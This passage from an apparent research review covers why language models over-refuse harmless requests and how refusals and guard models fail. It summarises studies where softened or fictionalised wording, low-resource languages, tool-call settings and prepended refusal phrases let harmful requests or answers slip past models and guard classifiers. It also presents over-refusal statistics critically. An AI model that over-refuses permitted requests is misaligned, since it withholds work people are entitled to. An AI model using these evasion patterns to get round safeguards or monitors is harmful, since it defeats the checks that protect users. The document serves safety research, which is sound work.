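All these figures come from searching the responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method counts answers that start with an apology as refusals, and refusals in unusual words as answers. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, shows how large the error can be. Over 7,664 requests, matching opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when two other language models judged its responses. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching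 gave a lower rate than the judges did, 7.0% compared with 11.5%. Phrase matching probably works better on the models that Xue and colleagues trained, because these had just learned to refuse in stock phrases. Errors in phrase matching are unlikely to explain a fall from 57% to 21%, but they could explain some of the smaller differences.

### The apology and the reason

Developers can change the refusals in safety training data as well as the requests. A typical refusal in a safety dataset opens with a stock apology and then gives a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim separated the apology from the reason while keeping the harmful requests the same.

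The researchers fine-tuned four small models that had no earlier training in following instructions. They trained each model on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. If all examples count equally, the refusals have a fifth of the weight, as they do when α is 0.2. A larger language model rewrote the refusals for each condition. A judge model graded the results and counted partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures to comply.

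The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that sound risky, so a higher share is better. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests.

| Refusals used in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Apology only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
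| Reason, then apology | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Training on the same 256 harmful requests thus produced very different rates of false refusal. After training with apologies and reasons, Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training with reasons alone, it explained how to blow up the balloon but still objected to a question about blowing up a house.

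The wording of the apology mattered less than its regularity. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With 15 different apologies instead of one, compliance was 55%, higher than with a single apology but still well below the 71% with reasons alone.

A likely explanation is that a fixed opening turns refusal into one early choice. The model can reduce its loss considerably by learning when to produce the same few words, and it can often make that choice from an alarming word in the request. A reason such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is harder to predict without considering what the user wants to do. General reasons such as "this kind of behavior is illegal" fit many requests equally well, which may be why they helped less.

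Two measurements support this account. Llama's first word was more predictable after training with apologies, on both harmful and risky-sounding requests. Kim and Kim also examined which words in 79 XSTest requests most affected the response. In the model trained with apologies, these were risky words in 61% of cases and irrelevant words in 30%. In the model trained on reasons alone, they were relevant to the request's meaning in 99% of cases. People assigned these labels partly by judgement, since "shoot" in a question about photography could be labelled either risky or relevant.

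A further experiment is better evidence about cause because it varied only which requests were answered with an apology. Kim and Kim chose harmful requests that contained one of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They trained five models, one for each word. In each model's training data, the responses to requests containing that word (about 51 requests) included an apology, and the other responses gave only reasons. They then tested every model on 50 harmless requests per word.

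For each word, compliance was lowest in the model that had learned to apologise for it. Compared with a model trained only on reasons, compliance fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot", from 64% to 52% for "steal" and from 80% to 70% for "drug". The fall for "kill", from 82% to 76%, was a difference of three requests. "Money" had the largest fall, from 60% to 36%, but compliance with money requests also dropped to 42% in all four models that had learned to apologise for a different word, so most of that fall must have another cause.

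### What the remedy costs

Dropping the apology did not make Llama much less safe. On four further test sets, which include disguised harmful requests, it complied 20% of the time after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both reasons and apologies. Its general ability was also about the same.

Mistral-7B had a larger increase in harmful compliance. Reasons that named the request raised its compliance on XSTest from 49% to 83%, but also raised its compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 0% to 8%. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how often harmless requests sound risky. If 10% of all requests are harmful and XSTest is typical of the rest, the formula from earlier implies that the change is worthwhile unless one missed harm matters more than about 38 false refusals. If only one harmless request in 20 resembles those in XSTest, and the model answers the others either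 way, the break-even point falls to about two.

The effect does not require fine-tuning. Kim and Kim also gave the untrained Llama a few sample exchanges to imitate, two of them about safety. It complied with 81% of XSTest prompts when the samples gave only reasons and 52% when they also contained apologies. On the two harmful sets, it complied with 6% of prompts with reasons alone and 3% to 4% with apologies added.

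Both remedies make it harder for a model to rely on surface cues. With matched examples, the subject of a request no longer predicts a refusal. Adding reasons to the responses means the model has to use more of the request to produce them. None of these studies combined the two remedies.

### How tests measure false refusal

XSTest includes harmful requests as well as harmless ones because a model that answered everything would never make a false refusal. Its graders sort responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal.

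*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended this design with XSB, a test of 340 safe and 240 unsafe requests of 12 types, including figures of speech, history, role-play and questions about fictional characters' private details. Language models drafted the requests and people corrected them. Where possible, the unsafe version changes only the element that made the original safe, so a question about strangling tangled Christmas lights becomes one about strangling a person. XSB also marks the word in each request most likely to trigger a refusal.

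People graded the responses of four models. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe requests and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%, compared with 21.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27.4% for Qwen2-VL. (The last figure is the sum of the full and partial refusals in the results table; the text gives 57.2%, which appears to be a mistake.) The two models that refused the fewest safe requests also refused the fewest unsafe ones, 81% and 84%, while Qwen2-VL refused 91%.

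Refusal rates varied widely between types of safe request. Qwen2-VL refused 48% of questions about historical events, such as the consequences of a massacre, but none of the requests for definitions, one of which asked for the chemical composition of a nerve agent. A frightening word was evidently not enough to make it refuse. But most types have only 25 safe requests, so each response changes the rate by four percentage points.

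Grading rules also affect the results. If a model replied that it didn't know Harry Potter's passport number, Yuan and colleagues counted this as a partial refusal. Jordan counted a similar reply, that fictional characters have no passport number, as compliance, because it gives the user the correct information.

In a companion test, MS-XSB, Yuan and colleagues placed requests inside longer conversations. The test has 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or an ethics course, each with 20 requests that are safe in that setting but often unsafe outside it. Qwen2-VL refused around 70% of these requests, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with over 60% on average.

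These rates are hard to compare with those from single requests. The model saw the description of the scenario only on the first turn. After that, it saw just the new request and up to four of its own previous responses, so it had to infer the setting from what it had written. Some refusals may therefore be reasonable responses to missing context, and a model that refused early on would have had fewer signs later that the setting was harmless.

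### Harmless tasks on harmful text

A request can contain harmful text even when the task is harmless. A moderator might want to know whether a threatening message is angry or sarcastic, and a translator might need a hateful post in another language. Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeConstellations* that language models still refuse to process such text when the task is translation or sentiment analysis. This is a particular problem for companies that send thousands of messages through the same template, because the harmful text is what they need processed and they can't leave it out.

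Refusals were rarer in XSB. One of its categories has 35 requests for a harmless operation on a risky sentence, such as translating a question about bomb-making into Spanish, and none of the four models refused more than two of them (5.7%). The XSB sentences are short and obviously harmless to translate, which could explain the difference.

Translation can still be harmful. Translating a bomb-making manual gives the user instructions for making a bomb, while translating a question about bombs does not. A model that considered only the task would translate both, and one that considered only the wording of the text would refuse both, so the decision has to depend on what the user would have at the end.

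### False refusal in 2026

Jordan tested six commercial models in August 2026 on the public test sets. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models both classified it as one. FalseReject is a newer collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and StrongREJECT contains harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
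| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

XSTest no longer distinguishes between these six models. None of them refused more than 3% of its safe requests, whereas Llama 2 refused 38% in 2023. The test has been public since then, so developers may have trained their models on similar requests. The harder test sets don't reflect what people typically ask, since OR-Bench-Hard consists of requests chosen because strong models struggled with them.

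The table covers only refusals that the models wrote. A separate classifier stopped Opus 5 from answering another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. The classifier also blocked 16.3% of StrongREJECT prompts, which explains most of the model's low figure on that benchmark.

Models with fewer false refusals were not always much less safe. Gemini 3 Flash refused a third as many FalseReject requests as Haiku 4.5, but its refusal rate on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT was only three percentage points lower.

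These false refusals were mostly consistent. Jordan put each refused harmless request to the same model four more times, and only 2% to 15% of the requests, depending on the model, received both refusals and answers. A looser rule for cases where the judges disagreed raises that range to 22% to 35%. Even so, something about the request, rather than randomness in how a model chooses its words, seems to cause most of these refusals.

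Specialists can face much higher refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology requests written to be legitimate research questions, and three models refused more than half of them. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless requests but only 51.9% of a borderline set. If refusal tracked risk, the borderline rate should have been higher. The reversal came from four areas of biology that involve design, which suggests that the subject influenced refusal more than the danger did.

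Developers report lower rates in their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports tests with harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Without standing instructions or the production classifiers, Fable 5.1 refused none of them and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. Opus 5 refused 15.7% of the requests in FalseReject, so the choice of requests can change the measured rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra, also released in September, as less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings, and as handling harmful requests more safely.

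Fable 5.1 had a low rate of false refusals, but in the same configuration, 5.3% of its responses to harmful requests gave some help with the harm, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failing responses discouraged drug use but included practical detail. With the standing instructions used on Anthropic's website, the harmful share fell to 0.5%, and false refusals rose from zero to 0.34%.

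## What happens when a harmful request is worded differently

A model that has learned to refuse certain wording should miss harmful requests that are worded differently. Two studies that tested this seem to contradict each other. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed the overtly negative wording from standard harmful requests, and models that had seldom given a harmful answer to the originals usually gave one to the new versions. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a small model refused every harmful request, whether or not the request contained alarming words.

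### Rewriting the standard test requests

Golchin and Wetter used AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three public collections of harmful requests that researchers often use to measure how reliably models refuse. They had GPT-5.1 replace words and phrases that have negative connotations in each request with neutral ones, and move the request from the real world into a fictional setting. The new version had to imply the harmful aim instead of stating it, and keep all the relevant details.

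GPT-5.1 also judged the responses. A response to a rewritten request counted as a successful attack only if it was unsafe given the original aim and its details would be usable in the real world. A response to an original request only had to be unsafe, so the standard was stricter for rewritten requests. The table gives the average attack success rate across ten models.

| Test set | Requests used | Original wording | Rewritten once |
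|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

StrongREJECT is a useful check because Golchin and Wetter designed their method around the other two sets. The rate rose sharply for every model. On AdvBench, it rose from 0% to 95.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2.4% to 79.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had the lowest rate of the ten models after rewriting. When GPT-5.1 revised the failed versions for a few more rounds, every model reached at least 90%. Those later figures partly measure persistence, since failed requests got several more chances.

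Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on the negative wording, and that tests full of such wording overestimate how safe models are.

### Repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench

In the same study, Golchin and Wetter checked how varied the test requests are. They used a language model to represent each request's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated the similarity of every pair. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-duplicates at a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical, and over 11% are almost exact copies at 0.99.

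At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench requests are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K mathematics problems. HarmBench is much more varied, but about 16% of its requests are still duplicates at that threshold, compared with 3.5% of a matching GSM8K sample.

Near-duplicate requests make a refusal rate look more precise than it is, because a model that refuses one version will usually refuse the others. For this reason, Golchin and Wetter kept only one request from each group of near-duplicates in AdvBench, which left the 207 in the table above.

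They also argue that real attackers' requests are rarely as open about a crime as these are. This is plausible, but they compared the test sets with mathematics problems, not with a sample of real misuse.

### Harm against trigger words

Kwon sorted existing requests, without rewording them, into four groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they contained any of a list of trigger words. Kwon pre-registered the test, fixing the word list and the labels before looking at any results. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, refused.

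| | With trigger words | Without trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests | 59% | 8% |

Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, with trigger words a secondary influence that shows up as false refusals.

The two scores of 100% do not rule out a moderate effect of trigger words, because a model that already refuses everything cannot refuse more when the words are present. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily. That model refused 66% of harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without.

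Kwon calls this effect small but real. But with 120 requests per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +19 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 240 requests in the two harmful groups all came from AdvBench, where Golchin and Wetter found only 207 that were clearly different from one another.

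The harmless requests with trigger words came from XSTest and those without came from Alpaca, so the gap between 59% and 8% partly reflects other differences between these collections. Kwon therefore treats it as an upper limit on the effect of the trigger words. Comparing harmful with harmless requests has a similar problem, since a model that simply recognised AdvBench's repetitive style would also refuse both harmful groups. Comparing the two harmful groups with each other avoids this problem, but they contain different requests, which may differ in subject or severity as well as vocabulary.

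### Why both results can hold

Kwon's harmful requests without trigger words still state what the person wants to do. Asking how to poison a neighbour is plainly harmful even without the word "kill", and a model can recognise that from the rest of the sentence. Golchin and Wetter changed the vocabulary, hid the aim and moved the request into fiction. They report only the combined effect of these changes, so we cannot tell how much of that effect came from vocabulary.

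One model can produce both patterns, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 0.5. Trigger words add 0.6 to the score, a plainly stated harmful aim adds 0.8, and a hidden one adds only 0.2.

| Request | Score with trigger words | Score without trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, aim stated plainly | 1.4 (refused) | 0.8 (refused) |
| Harmful, aim hidden | 0.8 (refused) | 0.2 (answered) |
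| Harmless | 0.6 (refused) | 0.0 (answered) |

Kwon's experiment covers the top and bottom rows, where trigger words seem to matter only for harmless requests. Golchin and Wetter moved from the top left cell to the middle right one. To separate the effects of the changes, they would also have needed to test requests with a hidden aim and alarming words, and versions with and without the fictional setting.

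Golchin and Wetter tested Qwen2.5-7B, a larger version of Kwon's main model, on AdvBench. Rewriting the requests raised the attack success rate from 4.4% to 92.3%, so neither the model family nor the test set explains why the two studies disagree. Size may contribute, but the larger commercial models did only a little better than Qwen2.5-7B on the rewritten requests.

Two further studies changed fewer things at a time. Zhang and colleagues, whose tests with added words were described earlier, also replaced a single alarming word in harmful requests with a milder synonym. This lowered refusal by 8 to 23 percentage points in eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Vocabulary alone therefore has some effect on whether models refuse harmful requests, even in models smaller than Kwon's. About a quarter of the requests could not be reworded this way, because no synonym kept the meaning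 and lost the harmful association.

A model seems more likely to answer a harmful request that states its aim less plainly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Two language models checked that the intent stayed the same across versions, and two people confirmed this for a sample. Karne gave each version to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%).

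Those indirect requests could still draw out the harmful content that the blunt versions asked for. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. Two automated graders compared its answers with what the original request had asked for, and in 297 of these cases both rated at least one answer harmful.

Blunt wording usually contains harsher words, so Karne's versions do not completely separate the effect of vocabulary from that of how plainly the request is stated. Still, the four studies are fairly consistent. Removing alarming words makes a modest difference while the aim remains obvious, and hiding the aim makes a much larger one. How much a fictional setting adds is still unknown.

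### How the judges affect the figures

Kwon detected refusals by searching for set phrases, the same error-prone method that Xue and colleagues used. Golchin and Wetter used GPT-5.1 as the judge, which should be more accurate, but it judged responses to requests that it had rewritten itself. In their check of 100 responses, it agreed with the majority verdict of three human experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% of the time on whether the details were usable.

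Errors of that size cannot explain the main result. Even if a tenth of the verdicts were wrong and every error overstated the harm, the attack success rate on AdvBench would still be about 78%. It is harder to judge whether advice from a fictional setting would work in reality, and the experts agreed with one another on this only 77% of the time.

A judge's verdict can also depend heavily on which request it sees next to the answer. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks and defences, describes a test in which HarmBench's judge assessed the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised version. The share it rated harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Golchin and Wetter judged answers against the original aim, as did Karne, which is the right comparison for testing whether the person got the harmful help they wanted.

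Refusals can fall much more than harm rises. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one word, refusals fell by up to 23 points, but the harmfulness of the responses, as rated by a guard model, rose by at most 4 points. Some of the new answers were presumably vague or harmless.

### Whether the model still registers the harm

A model that answers a request with a hidden harmful aim might have failed to detect the aim, or it might have detected it and answered anyway. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In Kwon's four-group test, a probe trained to detect harm gave nearly the same average score to harmful requests with trigger words (0.983) and without them (0.982). This suggests that Qwen's internal activity reflected the harm even when those words were absent.

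*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how often probes score a random malicious request above a random harmless one. That rate fell from 100% to below 10% when the words that best predicted the label were removed. Guessing would give 50%, so the probes then ranked most pairs the wrong way round. The words that best predict a label need not be alarming, so a list of trigger words drawn up in advance could miss them.

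Karne's measurements suggest that softer wording weakens the model's internal signal of harm. In Gemma, this signal was strongest for blunt requests and fell as the wording softened, although the intent had not changed. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt and answered when softer, the signal fell by 3.8 standard deviations (measured by how much it varies among ordinary harmless requests). Making the model act more reliably on this signal would therefore not be enough, because softer wording has already weakened it.

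### Models from the second half of 2026

The commercial models that Golchin and Wetter tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle rewording better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, gave harmless responses to single harmful requests at high rates. The six commercial models that Jordan tested in August 2026 also refused most StrongREJECT requests. But neither result comes from comparing different wordings of the same request, and older models also did well on StrongREJECT before the requests were rewritten.

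The closest evidence comes from *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on stereotypes, hate speech and discriminatory code. The average attack success rate was 23% for direct requests and 78% when a conversation of several turns implied the harm. The number of turns changed along with the wording, so the difference can't be attributed to wording alone. Nobody appears to have published a test of these models that changes only the wording.

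### Guard models have the same weakness

If a guard model and the model it protects depended on different cues, the guard could catch requests that the protected model missed. Karne tested this with four guard models, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless requests. Gemma answered 344 requests only when they were worded more softly, and the last column shows how many of these got past each guard.

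| Guard model | Flagged when indirect | Flagged when direct | Flagged when blunt | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

All four guard models flagged fewer requests as the wording became less direct, and Gemma also became more willing to answer. A guard model's score on a standard test therefore overstates how much protection the guard adds, because it counts many requests that the model it guards would have refused anyway. Combining two guards helped little. Karne tested pairs that blocked a request if either guard flagged it, and with the overall false-alarm rate held at 1%, no pair did better than the best single guard.

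Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's internal activity without changing the text of the requests. Among indirect requests that Gemma had answered, adding the average difference in activity between indirect and blunt requests raised the share Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. When Karne calculated that difference from harmless requests instead, the share rose to 96%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm, though Karne tried this on only one guard model.

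Training can weaken this dependence. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 harmful requests and tested it on other requests. The guard then caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but it also began to flag 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Every indirect request in its training data was harmful, so it had learned to use indirect wording as a new cue. Adding three versions of harmless requests to the training data reduced those false alarms to 1.1%, while the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. However, it flagged 9.4% of the safe requests in XSTest, up from 0.4% before the training.

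### Refusal phrases that make harmful answers look safe

Some guard models also check answers, where a different cue can mislead them. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that a stock refusal phrase in a harmful answer can lead a guard model to label the whole answer safe. This can happen without an attacker, since chatbots sometimes object to a request and then help anyway.

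The likely cause is in the training data. WildGuardMix, the data used to train WildGuard, contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A guard model can therefore do well in training by labeling any answer that contains a refusal phrase "unharmful", much as a language model can learn refusal triggers from one-sided examples.

Feng and colleagues added three refusal phrases, one at a time, to the start of 282 harmful answers. WildGuard, a guard model, had caught 67.4% of the original answers, but it labelled more than half of those safe after at least one of the phrases was added. These missed answers made up 37.7% of all 282, compared with 0.7% when the added text was one of three sentences that did not express a refusal.

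The effect grew as the phrase became a more complete refusal. A two-word fragment changed WildGuard's verdict on 4.6% of the answers, a full sentence on 21.4%, and a full sentence with an apology on 37.7%. Smaller guard models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

Two guard models trained on data from Aegis 2.0 were barely affected. Refusal phrases changed their verdicts on 5.6% and 4.9% of the answers, and the other sentences changed them on 5.3% and 3.5%. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 artificial safe answers, which contain explanations and offers of other help as well as plain refusals. This fits the training-data explanation, but the guard models also differ in other ways.

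The weakness can also affect research results. GuardReasoner-8B, which rated the responses for Zhang and colleagues, changed its verdict on 16.0% of the answers, so their estimate of how much harm increased may be somewhat inaccurate.

To repair the guard models, Feng and colleagues searched each one for the components that contributed most to the error and switched them off, without retraining the rest. This removed 0.7% to 8.6% of the components they considered. The table shows the share of harmful answers that a refusal phrase at the start could hide.

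| Guard model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 16.39% | 3.44% |

The repair also worked on a second test set, where the average fell from 20.4% to 4.1%. It helped even when the phrase came in the middle or at the end of an answer, although the search had used only phrases at the start. On unaltered answers, the average share of harm that the guard models caught rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. Their F1 score hardly changed, which implies that they also raised more false alarms.

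The search and these tests used the same three phrases, so the results are weaker evidence about refusals that are worded differently. The two GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, kept more than half of their original error.

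## Refusal in other languages and in tool use

Chatbots mostly learn to refuse in English conversation. A person who writes to one in Tajik, or a hospital that connects one to its patient records, takes it out of that setting, usually without trying to get around its safeguards. These are natural shifts, in which the language or setting changes but the harm stays the same.

### Refusal rates by language

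*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) describes two 2023 studies of low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. The studies found that translating harmful requests into these languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards and made harmful answers more likely.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. High-resource languages such as German make up more than 1% of it each, and low-resource ones such as Swahili and Khmer less than 0.1%. The table shows how often each model refused translations of the same 572 harmful requests.

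| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

Mid-resource languages averaged 78.9%. False refusals stayed fairly rare, at 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so the main change was in how many harmful requests were missed.

Refusal can also weaken in languages with plenty of training text. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

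As with rewording a request, switching its language can reduce refusals more than it increases harm, especially if the model writes that language badly. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, reports that Qwen2.5-14B complied with about 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian, but that only 16% counted as successful attacks.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports how often models gave harmful answers to 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests in English, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter version gave far fewer in Slovenian (7.4%) and Latvian (5.6%), but more in English (3.3%).

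A joint test by government AI safety bodies, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap. It covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and people checked the responses. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. The models were larger than those Aziz and colleagues used, which may partly explain the difference. The measure was also more lenient, since a response could be acceptable without being a refusal, and some requests were harmless.

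There is less evidence about the newest models. Anthropic tests its models in seven languages but publishes only the combined refusal rates. By Aziz and colleagues' measure, four of those languages are high-resource and three are in the middle group, so the tests don't cover low-resource languages.

### Poor understanding or a restraint that doesn't carry over

Refusal rates alone can't show why a model answers harmful requests in Yoruba. It may fail to work out what the requests mean, or it may process the meaning well enough but in a form that doesn't lead to refusal. More Yoruba text in training would help with the first problem, while the second might need only a change to the safety training.

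*Lost in Translation? (2026)*, a comparison of three models in six languages, attributes some of the failures to refusal that depends on surface cues. That is plausible, but refusal rates would also differ between languages if the models understood some languages less well.

Researchers have therefore looked at the models' internal activity. They average a model's activity over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

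direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

A new request's position along this direction is its harm score. If the model has no usable information about harm in Yoruba, harmful and harmless Yoruba requests should get similar scores.

Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, because harmful and harmless requests were often poorly separated outside English. Ivanova found the same poor separation in Qwen2.5-14B. In the table, a separation score of 1 would mean two tight, distant clusters, and a score of about 0 would mean overlapping ones. The last column shows what happened when Ivanova strengthened the model's internal English refusal signal.

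| Language | Harmful requests complied with | Separation | Complied with after strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |

Compliance was much higher in the three languages with the weakest separation. In Tajik and Bashkir, a stronger signal restored only some of the refusals. These results come from one model and machine translations, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of related languages.

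Aziz and colleagues favour the second explanation. They took the direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in many cases where the model seldom refused. But scores in low-resource languages were lower overall, so fewer harmful requests scored high enough for the model to refuse.

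Suppose a model refuses any request whose harm signal scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score around 8 and harmless ones around 2. In Khmer, they score around 4 and 0. A threshold of 2 would still separate the two kinds well, but at 5 the model answers nearly every Khmer request. Karne found a similar drop in the harm signal when English requests were worded more softly.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Ivanova's separation score depends on how tightly requests cluster overall, so differences in topic and length can lower it even if one direction separates harmful from harmless requests well. The languages tested also differ, since Aziz and colleagues did not include Tajik or Bashkir.

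Neither measure shows conclusively that a model has recognised harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, as in Kwon's test. Differences in style between the collections may remain after translation, so the scores could partly reflect which collection a request came from.

Changing the threshold provides some further evidence. Aziz and colleagues gave a simple classifier 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, then used it to strengthen or weaken the harm signal during generation. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. So few examples could hardly teach a model a language, which suggests that the model already had much of the necessary information. But it still failed to refuse some harmful requests after the signal was strengthened, so the study's title overstates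 its results.

Another approach is to train refusal in one language and test it in others. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with versions of Llama from which other developers had removed most refusals. They trained these models on harmful requests, each paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. Training only in English reduced the small model's average rate of harmful answers in six lower-resource languages from 59.0% to 3.3%. The large model's average fell from 68.7% to 9.1%, but its rate in Slovenian was still 19.8%.

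Restraint learned in English can therefore largely carry over to other languages. Training the large model on all 12 languages lowered the figure further, to 0.8%. The small model did slightly worse when trained on all 12 languages (6.0%) than on English alone, despite having 12 times as many examples. This weakens the researchers' general conclusion that English-only training is insufficient. Since the examples rewarded only refusals, some of the improvement may also come from refusing more requests of every kind.

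A simpler test would be to have the model translate each request into English or explain it, then compare refusal only on the requests it translated or explained correctly. General ability in a language is a rougher guide to whether the model understood a request. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists test scores of 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba for its models, compared with 96.6% to 99.6% in Arabic. If the best of these models still refused less often in Yoruba, poor understanding would be an unlikely reason.

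### What models refuse to say and what they do

An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to transfer money or look up a record. The model writes a tool call, a structured instruction that names the tool and gives its inputs, and other software carries it out. Safety training that rewards a model for writing "I can't help with that" doesn't necessarily affect which tool calls it writes.

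Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared how models respond to harmful requests in conversation and in tool use. They wrote 384 such requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in one version for plain conversation and another for a model with tools. Another language model judged whether the conversational response was a refusal. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it requested protected data or left a required approval blank.

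The table shows how often each model made an unsafe call, depending on whether it had refused the same request in conversation. The last column follows from the other two and the overall rates that Gupta and colleagues report.

| Model | Refused in conversation | Unsafe call after a refusal in conversation | Unsafe call otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
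| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

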